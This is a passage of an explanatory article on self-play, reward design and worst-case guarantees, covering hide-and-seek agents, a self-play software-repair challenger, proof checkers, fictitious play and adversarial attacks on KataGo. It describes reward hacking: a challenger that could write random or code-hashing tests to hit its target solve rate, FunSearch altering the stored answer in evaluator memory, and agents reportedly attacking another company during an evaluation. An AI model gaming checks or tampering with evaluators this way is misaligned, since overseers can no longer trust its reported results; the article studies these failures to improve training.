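| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters |
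| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Instead, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and "surf" to the shelter. This works because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that holds the box it is standing on therefore moves the box too, which a child on a real box could not do.

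The agents found other gaps between the simulator and a real playground. In an early version, the play area had no edge, and according to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever, so they always won. The researchers added walls around the area and the penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the project that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways the designers did not intend.

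Box surfing is a debatable example of reward hacking, because the seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders and did find them. But anyone who wanted strategies that would work in the physical world did not get them. The people who wrote the reward and the simulator were best placed to predict the agents' behavior, yet they did not predict the last two stages. Someone who knows only the reward can predict that the hiders will try to stay out of sight, but has little basis for predicting how.

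The reward did not determine how many stages the agents went through. When the researchers varied the starting conditions less, the agents went through fewer stages and sometimes settled on simpler strategies, such as carrying a box as a shield.

Competition led the hiders to counter box surfing by locking the boxes, but this only partly worked. Their reward kept falling even after they learned to do it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Self-play pushes each side to counter the other's exploits, but it gives neither side a reason to avoid exploits of its own.

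### A challenger that sets tasks for a solver

Many useful tasks, such as fixing software, have no natural opponent for self-play. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) have one language model play two roles. As the *challenger*, it receives a working program, introduces a bug and supplies tests that the original program passes and the broken one fails. As the *solver*, it tries to repair the broken program. They hope the challenger will keep setting tasks at the limit of what the solver can do, so that both improve.

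The solver's reward is 1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. The challenger's reward depends on the *solve rate* $s$, which is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the challenger gets

$$r(s) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\,s$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, it gets −α. If automatic checks find that the bug is not valid, it gets −1.

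Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically gave the solver eight attempts at each bug. The challenger's reward is 1 − 1.8 × ⅛ = 0.775 if the solver succeeds once, 0.1 if it succeeds four times, and −0.8 if it succeeds every time or never. The challenger therefore gets the highest reward for bugs that are hard but not impossible for the solver.

The challenger's reward is highest when one attempt in eight succeeds, but the challenger cannot choose the number of successes. At best it can choose a bug that each attempt fixes with some probability $p$. If $p$ is ⅛, all eight attempts fail about 34% of the time, and the challenger then gets −0.8. Its average reward is therefore higher with a slightly easier bug.

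The best $p$ follows from a short calculation. With eight successes, the formula for intermediate solve rates already gives −0.8, so only the case of no successes needs a correction, from 1 down to −0.8. If the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, and the challenger's average reward for a valid bug is

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

This is highest where $8(1-p)^7 = 1$, which gives

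$$p^* = 1 - 8^{-1/7} \approx 0.257$$

The challenger's reward is therefore highest when the solve rate $p$ is about 26%, or roughly two successes in eight. The value of α changes the size of the reward but not the best $p$. Wei and colleagues give the optimum as around 0.2, and the reward curve is fairly flat there.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Challenger's average reward |
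|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 25.7% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 75% | almost 0% | −0.35 |

The designers want a solve rate like this to mean that the solver is working on problems it can almost solve. But the challenger gets the same reward for any task with that solve rate, including tasks that teach the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues work out how a sufficiently capable challenger could exploit this.

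The challenger's simplest way to get the highest average reward available is to write a test that draws a random number and passes 26% of the time, whatever the solver has done. The solver then succeeds only by luck, so training changes its weights at random.

Requiring tests to give the same answer every time doesn't solve the problem. The challenger could write a test that computes a random-looking number from the text of the solver's code and passes the code if the number falls in the lowest 26% of the range. The verdict on a given repair would never change, but it would be unrelated to whether the repair works. If the designers also require the original program to pass, the challenger can add an exception for that program's exact text.

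If the designers gave the challenger no control over the tests, it could put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find it. The solver could then make the program worse but not better, so its best response would be to do nothing. Wei and colleagues think this would be hard to prevent in theory as long as the challenger can write any program.

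Even a challenger with much less freedom could keep setting one narrow kind of task and adjust only the difficulty. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can add digits whenever the solver improves. It can also combine several tasks into one. Suppose the solver fixes a certain kind of bug 64% of the time. A task with three such bugs has a solve rate of 0.64³, or about 26%, if the bugs are independent. When the solver improves to 80% on each bug, the challenger can move to six bugs, and the solve rate is 0.8⁶, again about 26%. The solver learns something this way, but only about one kind of bug, and it eventually stops improving.

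Wei and colleagues present these strategies as a theoretical analysis. In their actual training, the model's scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems. However, the results hardly changed when they replaced the challenger's reward with one that did not depend on the solve rate. They suspect that a single noisy number from a few attempts gives the challenger too little information about what makes a bug hard. So the challenger probably never learned to maximize its reward very well, and the good results do not show what would happen if it did.

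They therefore recommend basing the challenger's tasks on a wide range of real code and not letting training move the challenger far from its original instructions, which means deliberately stopping short of full optimization. This also means that success with a weak challenger is poor evidence that the same reward would work with a strong one.

A related method has failed in practice. PAIRED, which Dharna and colleagues describe, trains an adversary to create environments that one agent handles well and a second handles badly. The adversary and the first agent both get more reward as the gap between the two agents' scores widens. The researchers tried this in a robotics simulation where the adversary controlled the physical forces acting on the agents. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the agents, and it applied stronger forces to the second while making the task easier for the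 first. The gap grew, but the second agent no longer got the fair challenges it was supposed to learn from. The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the agents apart.

### Why Go leaves fewer loopholes

AlphaZero and KataGo also generate their own training games, but unlike the challenger, neither player can make the result random or rewrite the rules in its own favor. The rules of Go fix the legal moves and the scoring, and a simple program determines the winner.

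Go is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. No result is better than another for both players, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. The challenger and solver, however, can both do better in one result than in another. If every attempt at a bug fails, the challenger gets −0.8 and the solver gets −1. At the challenger's preferred solve rate, the challenger averages 0.37 and the solver averages −0.49.

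The difference matters most when training stops making progress. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player can do better by changing strategy, neither strategy has a weakness an opponent could exploit, which is what the designers hoped for. When the challenger uses a random test, neither role can do better by changing strategy either, but the solver has learned nothing about fixing software. Wei and colleagues therefore expect extensive self-play to lead to superhuman play in games like Go and chess, but advise against it for their own challenger.

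These protections apply only to the game as the program implements it. Hide-and-seek was also zero-sum, apart from the penalty for leaving the area, and the agents still exploited the physics. A short program can implement the rules of Go exactly, but a physics simulator only approximates the real world. The agents learn from the simulator's code, including its mistakes, so an exploit can be a good strategy in the simulated game and useless outside it.

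Even in Go, people can want something other than what the program counts as a win. AlphaGo's half-point victories would disappoint someone who wanted large ones, and the passing attack on KataGo depended on which scoring rules applied. But in Go these differences are few enough for a person to list. Listing them is much harder when the environment is a large piece of software, and harder still when the agent writes its own tasks.

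### Proof checkers

In mathematics, the reward and the wanted result can be almost the same. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies that every step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. It is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid proof, even one that looks convincing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound checker decides whether the agent has succeeded, the test for success matches the desired result.

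Ordinary software tests try only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A valid proof is stronger because it covers every case in the statement of the theorem.

The checker supports a very strong guarantee about the proof. If a sound checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or what objective the writer was trained on. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to prove theorems and only ten pass. All ten proofs are valid, so someone who uses only accepted proofs can rely on them completely, even though the agent fails 99% of the time.

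For the same reason, a long list of accepted proofs is little evidence of how the agent will behave when nothing checks its work. It does not show that the agent will prove the next theorem, that its summary of a proof is accurate, or that its unchecked code works.

Even when the wanted result is a proof, the reward matches it only if the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and a person has to check that. Suppose a mathematician wants a result about all whole numbers from 0 upward and accidentally adds the condition that the number is less than 0. No number satisfies both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

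Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also caution that some rewards used in mathematical training match the wanted result less closely. For instance, an agent rewarded for a correct final answer can earn some reward by guessing or by making mistakes that happen to cancel out.

The software that runs the check can be vulnerable as well. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise short programs, which an automatic evaluator then runs and scores. It led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Anyone can verify a proposed set without trusting FunSearch, by checking that no three of its points lie on a line.

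Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found ways to cheat the evaluator. Some of its programs returned the wrong type of number or changed variables they were not supposed to touch. In one case, it found the correct answer in the computer's memory, where the evaluator kept it for comparison, and altered that answer to make it easier to match. Much more capable agents can also show an interest in how scoring works. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the independent evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that such an interest was the apparent motive of OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation.

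Proofs have an advantage here because they can be checked separately from the agent that wrote them. Anyone who suspects tampering can copy the theorem and the proof to another computer, confirm that the statement is the intended one, and run a fresh copy of the checker. A proof that passes there is as trustworthy as one written by an honest mathematician, even if the agent tried to cheat on every other task.

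## What the theory of self-play promises about the worst case

Even in Go, where the reward nearly matches what people want, good average results don't guarantee good play in the worst case. There is a good argument that self-play should ensure it. If the current policy has a weakness, its opponent, a copy of the policy, can earn more reward by exploiting that weakness. Training shifts the copy toward the exploit and then the policy toward a defense. This should continue until neither side can gain by changing, which in a game like Go means that no weakness is left. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument and expect self-play to have already found the weaknesses that are easy to discover.

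### Best responses and exploitability

Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average result for a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. In a zero-sum game the opponent gets $-u(\pi, \sigma)$. The opponent's *best response* to $\pi$ is the policy that makes $u(\pi, \sigma)$ as low as possible. A player who expects to face a best response should choose the policy that does best against it, which secures the *minimax value* of the game:

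$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold that player to, provided that both may choose at random. A player with the right policy can therefore reveal it in advance without lowering that guarantee.

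A pair of policies $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing policy alone:

$$u(\pi, \sigma^*) \le u(\pi^*, \sigma^*) \le u(\pi^*, \sigma) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \sigma$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, $\pi^*$ then earns at least $v$ on average against every possible opponent. The exploitability of any policy $\pi$ is how far it can fall below that:

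$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. Consider a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of itself it averages exactly 0, as every policy does in this game. Other opponents do better or worse:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
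|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The policy's exploitability is 0.25, but no number of games against itself would reveal this. An opponent that always plays paper does reveal it, even though that opponent is a terrible player who loses every game to scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third has an exploitability of zero. But this policy also averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, even though always playing paper would win every game. A player with zero exploitability won't lose on average in a fair game, but isn't guaranteed to win.

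### What mathematicians have proved

The simplest kind of self-play, in which each new version learns to beat the one before it, fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the agent plays rock, the next version learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, but none is better than the others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too.

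*Fictitious play*, an algorithm from around 1950, avoids this problem by having each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose both players start with rock and switch moves whenever a new move is as good as the current one. They play rock once, paper twice, then scissors, rock and paper three times each. After 12 rounds, each has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times. The best response to a player who chooses moves with these frequencies gains only 1/12, or about 0.08, per game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

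Her theorem concerns the average policy, not the latest one. In round 12 both players chose paper, and a player who always chose paper would have an exploitability of 1. KataGo users normally run a single network, not a random mixture of all the networks from its training.

The theorem also allows convergence to be extremely slow. According to *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), the classical bound after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to

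$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of strategies available to the two players. In rock-paper-scissors this is $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. In a board game, however, a strategy is a complete plan for every position. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ different strategies. With that many, the bound would hardly shrink in any feasible amount of time.

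In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$, which would mean that four times as many rounds always halve the error. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted this for cases where players break ties between equally good moves in an unhelpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) then refuted the weaker conjecture, which excludes such tie-breaking. The 2026 result shows that for any rate $t^{-c}$, however small the positive exponent $c$, there is a game without ties in which play converges no faster. These are worst cases, and play in Go might converge much faster, but the theorem alone cannot show that a particular training run has lasted long enough.

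It also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

Tree search has a separate guarantee that applies during play. KataGo's search formula adds a term to each move's value that grows without limit while the move goes unvisited, so the search eventually returns to it. With unlimited visits, the search would follow every line of play to the end, where the rules determine the true result, and bad moves would get an ever smaller share of the visits. In a finite game where both players see everything, the search would therefore converge to perfect play even with a poor network, as long as the network gives every legal move some probability. In practice, the search can take impractically long to try a good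 move that the network gives a low probability.

*Counterfactual regret minimization* handles games with hidden information, such as poker. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A player's *regret* is how much more the player would have earned by using the best fixed strategy throughout, instead of the strategies actually used. The algorithm plays against itself and records a form of regret for each action at each decision point. It then takes actions more often the more it regrets not having taken them. After $T$ rounds, a player's average regret is at most

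$$\frac{\Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, $|I|$ is the number of the player's decision points, and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. The exploitability of each player's average policy is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets.

This bound lets us calculate in advance how many rounds of training guarantee a given average regret. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, each player has six decision points, at most two actions at each, and payoffs between −2 and 2. The bound is about $34/\sqrt{T}$, so about 11.5 million rounds guarantee an average regret below 0.01. The bound grows with the number of decision points, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful in larger games.

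### A poker program with a computed guarantee

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 319 trillion decision points. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved it. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that their program Cepheus trained on 4,800 processors for 68 days, using a faster version of counterfactual regret minimization.

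Training took only 1,579 rounds. With so many decision points, the bound above would allow a loss far larger than any player can suffer. The researchers also used the latest strategy instead of the average, so the original theorem didn't cover it. Their guarantee comes from a separate calculation, which found that a perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a *big blind* per hand against the finished strategy. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any shared cards.

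A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. Luck would typically move that total by about 39,000 big blinds either way, so even this opponent would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

This worst-case guarantee covers every opponent, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and requires no assumption about what the program "wants". It limits average losses over both seats but doesn't ensure that the program wins any particular hand. The dealer has an advantage of about 88 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the program loses on average when a perfect opponent deals. The guarantee doesn't cover other forms of poker, and it doesn't show that the program takes as much money as possible from weak players.

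### What Go programs lack

The poker program kept a separate entry for every decision point, except that exactly symmetric ones shared an entry, and it updated every entry in each round. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, far too many for such a table, so a Go program has to use a network that applies what it learned in some positions to others.

Self-play also trains the network mainly on positions that arise when the program plays itself. If both copies avoid a kind of position, the program may handle it badly without losing training games because of it. Training also makes small changes that seem to improve play against the current opponent, rather than computing an exact best response. In theory, training stops when neither side can gain by changing, but it can also stall when a change would help and neither side has found it.

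Even if training covered every position, the network might fail to learn the solution. Zhou and Riis (2022) investigated this in *Impartial Games* by training an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. The short rule for perfect play is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column.

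Suppose the heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 8s, 2s and 1s columns each contain an odd number of ones. Reducing the last heap from 9 to 2, which is 0010 in binary, makes every column even. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from that heap.

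Zhou and Riis's program gave 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. After about 4.2 million visits, it still hadn't settled on the winning move, which had received only about nine visits. The whole five-heap game has 3,840 positions. Unlimited visits would in principle correct the mistake, but increasing them a million-fold from a handful did not.

After training, the network correctly judged which side was winning in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose during much of the training on seven heaps, so it was getting better at beating them without learning to judge positions in general.

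The rule is hard to learn because it depends on every heap at once. If someone covers one heap, the others give almost no clue to who is winning. In Go or chess, part of the board usually gives some clue, so a network can improve gradually by learning approximate patterns.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables in the five-heap game, the program's choice of moves became about twice as accurate, but its estimates of who was winning hardly improved. They also kept the reward for winning the same but changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the original network learned it within ten rounds of training.

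The experiment shows that self-play with a reward for winning can fail to find a perfect strategy, even a simple one. Zhou and Riis do not claim to have proved that such programs can't master Nim. Their network was small, and they suggest that designs that ignore the order of the heaps might do better.

They also distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position that can arise. Their program chose the right opening move in five-heap Nim with 97.9% probability but failed in the position above. A champion's strong opening play can keep it out of positions it plays badly, but it loses that protection when someone starts it from an unusual position.

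The difference also appears in a much stronger program, Leela Chess Zero, which is open source and modeled on AlphaZero. In a game against the chess program Stockfish, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves and could not find the winning sequence even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that a traditional chess search would normally find the sequence almost instantly.

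### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

Whether self-play leads to general improvement also depends on how often strategies form cycles like rock, paper and scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game between agents can be split into two parts. In the *transitive* part, each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and its advantage over another agent $w$ is

$$f(v) - f(w)$$

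In the *cyclic* part of a game, each agent's gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. If a game has only a transitive part, beating the latest version is real progress. Self-play is then also efficient, because an agent learns more from an opponent of equal strength than from one it always beats. If the cyclic part is large, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against others.

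Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a cycle can go unnoticed in the available games. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is stronger. Similarly, a program that has beaten every known opponent might belong to a cycle with an undiscovered program that beats it.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this matters less among strong players. They picture the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width the amount of cycling. The top is wide in the middle, where players have many styles that beat one another, and narrow near its peak, where skill decides most games.

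"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains cycles of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The proof imagines players who each use their half of the board to encode an identification number in the order of their stones. Each player then reads the other's number, checks a prearranged table to see who is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show whether cycles are common or rare among strong players.

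The evidence for a narrow peak comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 search programs for each of several games, varying how far the programs looked ahead and their random choices. Cycles were most common at middling strength. For Go, they used a 3-by-3 board, and even there some cycling remained among the strongest programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found that cycles were most common at middling strength in records of human chess games, as did *JiangJun* (2023) for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

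These results support the claim that cycles are rare among strong players trying to play well in general. They are much weaker evidence that no strategy beats a particular strong player, because the samples did not come from a determined search for one. When Wang and colleagues searched for such a strategy, they found opponents that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

In the simplest version of the spinning top, every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy below it. Wang and colleagues' result contradicts this if KataGo is above the amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues also propose a looser version, in which a higher group of strategies does at least as well as a lower one when each group uses its best mixture. This version allows a weak strategy to beat a single strong one, but it supports a weaker conclusion about any single program because the advantage belongs to the group.

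As a remedy, their theory suggests training against a varied population instead of a single opponent. They prove that if the population contains a complete group of this kind, any new strategy that beats all its members belongs to a higher group. But nobody can tell how large the population must be without examining the entire game.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

When a game is too large to calculate the best response to an agent exactly, researchers can train an opponent to approximate it. They freeze the agent, which makes it part of the opponent's environment. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method. The method resembles AlphaZero's training, but the opponent's search uses the frozen agent's network to predict that agent's moves.

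The trained opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect best response would win at least as much. In seven small games where the researchers could compute the exploitability of partly trained policies exactly, the method found between 95% and 99.9% of it.

They also applied it to Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit poker, in which players can choose how much to bet. Their opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the program, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. An earlier method that used specialized knowledge of poker had won as much as 4,020 from the original Slumbot, so 1,259 was probably far below the program's true exploitability.

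In Go, Timbers and colleagues tested two agents trained like AlphaZero, each with 800 visits a move. The agents differed in how the targets for their forecasts were set during training. The stronger one won about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 Elo points. But the trained opponent won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger agent and 20% against the weaker one. Someone who chose between the agents by playing them against each other would have picked the one that seemed easier to exploit.

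That comparison is uncertain because both figures are lower limits, and further training showed that such limits can be far too low. Timbers and colleagues first trained the opponent against an agent with one visit per move, then gradually increased the visits to 800. They report that this raised the opponent's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give 90% against the agent without search and 65% at 800 visits. At 65%, the opponent gains an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 per game. If it plays each color equally often, the agent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were frozen, so their weaknesses had not changed, but the easier start helped the opponent find them.

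Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with a partly trained one. Their exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the partly trained policy was harder for an opponent to exploit. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent therefore needs to know both how much an opponent could gain and how much access, skill and computing time that would take.

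Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero agent with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The experiment therefore did not rule out that a clearly superhuman program would be much harder to exploit.

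## Testing the worst case: how superhuman Go programs were beaten

Unlike Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested a program, KataGo, that was clearly better than humans in normal games. They trained opponents against it using an approach that some of the team had first tried on simulated robots.

### A robot that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of each other, for at least 680 million time steps. This should have prepared the runner for many kinds of blocker.

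Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker got a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. It could play any number of games against the runner but had no access to the runner's weights.

The original blocker wins 47% of its games against this runner, and the new one wins 86%. The new blocker drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

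To find out why, Gleave and colleagues changed the runner's input so that it always showed the blocker in a normal starting position:

| | Original blocker wins | New blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker helps the runner against a normal opponent, but it causes the runner's losses against the new blocker, because the sight of that contorted body disrupts its movements. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games, so strangeness alone does not have this effect. Training had to find the particular positions that make the runner fall.

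The method worked better in some cases than in others. In a sumo game where falling over loses the match, the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

These results show that self-play had not brought the runner and blocker to an equilibrium, since a different blocker could do much better. But the robots were not superhuman, and a walking robot can fall after a small error in moving a leg. A Go program picks from separate moves and can look ahead before choosing one, so it might have been much harder to beat this way.

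### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only the usual moves in a game, placing a stone or passing. It could also submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can query it this way, and KataGo is free to download. KataGo's weights stayed fixed throughout, as they do when people use a downloaded program.

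Wang and colleagues looked for an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. The second condition rules out an opponent that is simply better at Go, which someone could train with enough computing power. The researchers also tracked how much computation the opponent needed.

The adversary started with random weights and used a much smaller network that needs about one-fiftieth of the computation per position that KataGo's does. It trained by playing against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

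Like the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained, the adversary uses its victim's network in its search to predict the victim's moves. On KataGo's turns, the search picks a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's network.

Suppose the adversary considers a trap that wins the game if KataGo ignores it and loses the game if KataGo responds correctly. A search that assumes the best reply gives the trap a value of −1. If KataGo's network gives the correct reply a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search gives the trap a value of

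$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$$

and the adversary will probably set it. A good player would never try this against another good player.

The shortcut treats KataGo as if it played without search, so it overestimates how often a searching KataGo will fall into a trap. Wang and colleagues also built a version of the adversary that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This version predicts KataGo's moves better but takes far more computation. An adversary that examines 600 positions, facing KataGo with 4,096 visits, could need about 2.5 million network evaluations to choose one move. They therefore used the shortcut for most of their results.

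An untrained network would lose every game to the finished KataGo and have no wins to learn from. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one. Once it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later one. It could also learn from lost games, because its network, like KataGo's, was trained to predict other things too, such as which player would own each point of the board.

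### The passing attack

The first adversary was trained only against KataGo playing without search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train that network.

The adversary takes firm control of one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board, apart from some scattered stones that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo then passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

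The researchers scored the games with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without human judgment. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color. The adversary's corner meets this condition, but KataGo's much larger area still contains the adversary's scattered stones, so its empty points count for nobody and the adversary wins.

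KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. It won the other three. After its last stone in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network evaluated the same games almost perfectly, so a network can learn to evaluate such positions if it trains on them.

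Much cruder opponents also exploited this weakness. A hand-written program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. An earlier KataGo network, the strongest of its size, lost every game to a program that chose random legal moves.

A small amount of search stops this attack. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and from 32 positions upward the attack no longer worked. A version of the adversary's search that used more compute raised its win rate to 88% at eight positions, but it won only 8% of games at sixteen. Once KataGo's search reaches a sequence in which both players pass, it gets the true result from the rules instead of relying on the network's prediction.

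### The dispute over the scoring rules

Human Go players instead agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. KataGo would easily win the published games under that procedure. Several participants in an online discussion of the result, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, therefore objected that the adversary wins on a technicality. One thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the way its human users want, even where a computer rule penalizes it.

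Tony Wang, one of the researchers, replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its training used many rule sets, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. The researchers chose the most common rule set in training and turned off the options that make KataGo pass more readily against humans. KataGo's developer estimated that this exact set made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% including sets that differ only in ways that don't matter here.

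Wang added that KataGo would not have won under any rule set of this type that it has ever supported. These rule sets automatically remove a stranded stone only if its owner could not save it even with unlimited moves in a row.

Another participant accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had been "trained to be aware" of the danger. Training could have taught it, but self-play may almost never produce a large area with stray enemy stones in it at a moment when passing loses, so the network would have had little chance to learn. This participant also argued that KataGo's network is meant to work with search, and that using more of the network's capacity on such unusual positions might make it weaker in real games.

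The disagreement is partly about which result is being predicted. The attack refutes the claim that KataGo without search reliably wins under the rules it trained on, but not the claim that KataGo wins as humans count the score. If such positions are rare in self-play, that would explain why KataGo failed, but the failure would still count against the first claim.

The point about search is a better defense of KataGo, since few people use the program without search. It also suggested a clear test of whether anyone could beat KataGo without relying on the scoring rules, even when the program used plenty of search.

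### From passing to the cyclic attack

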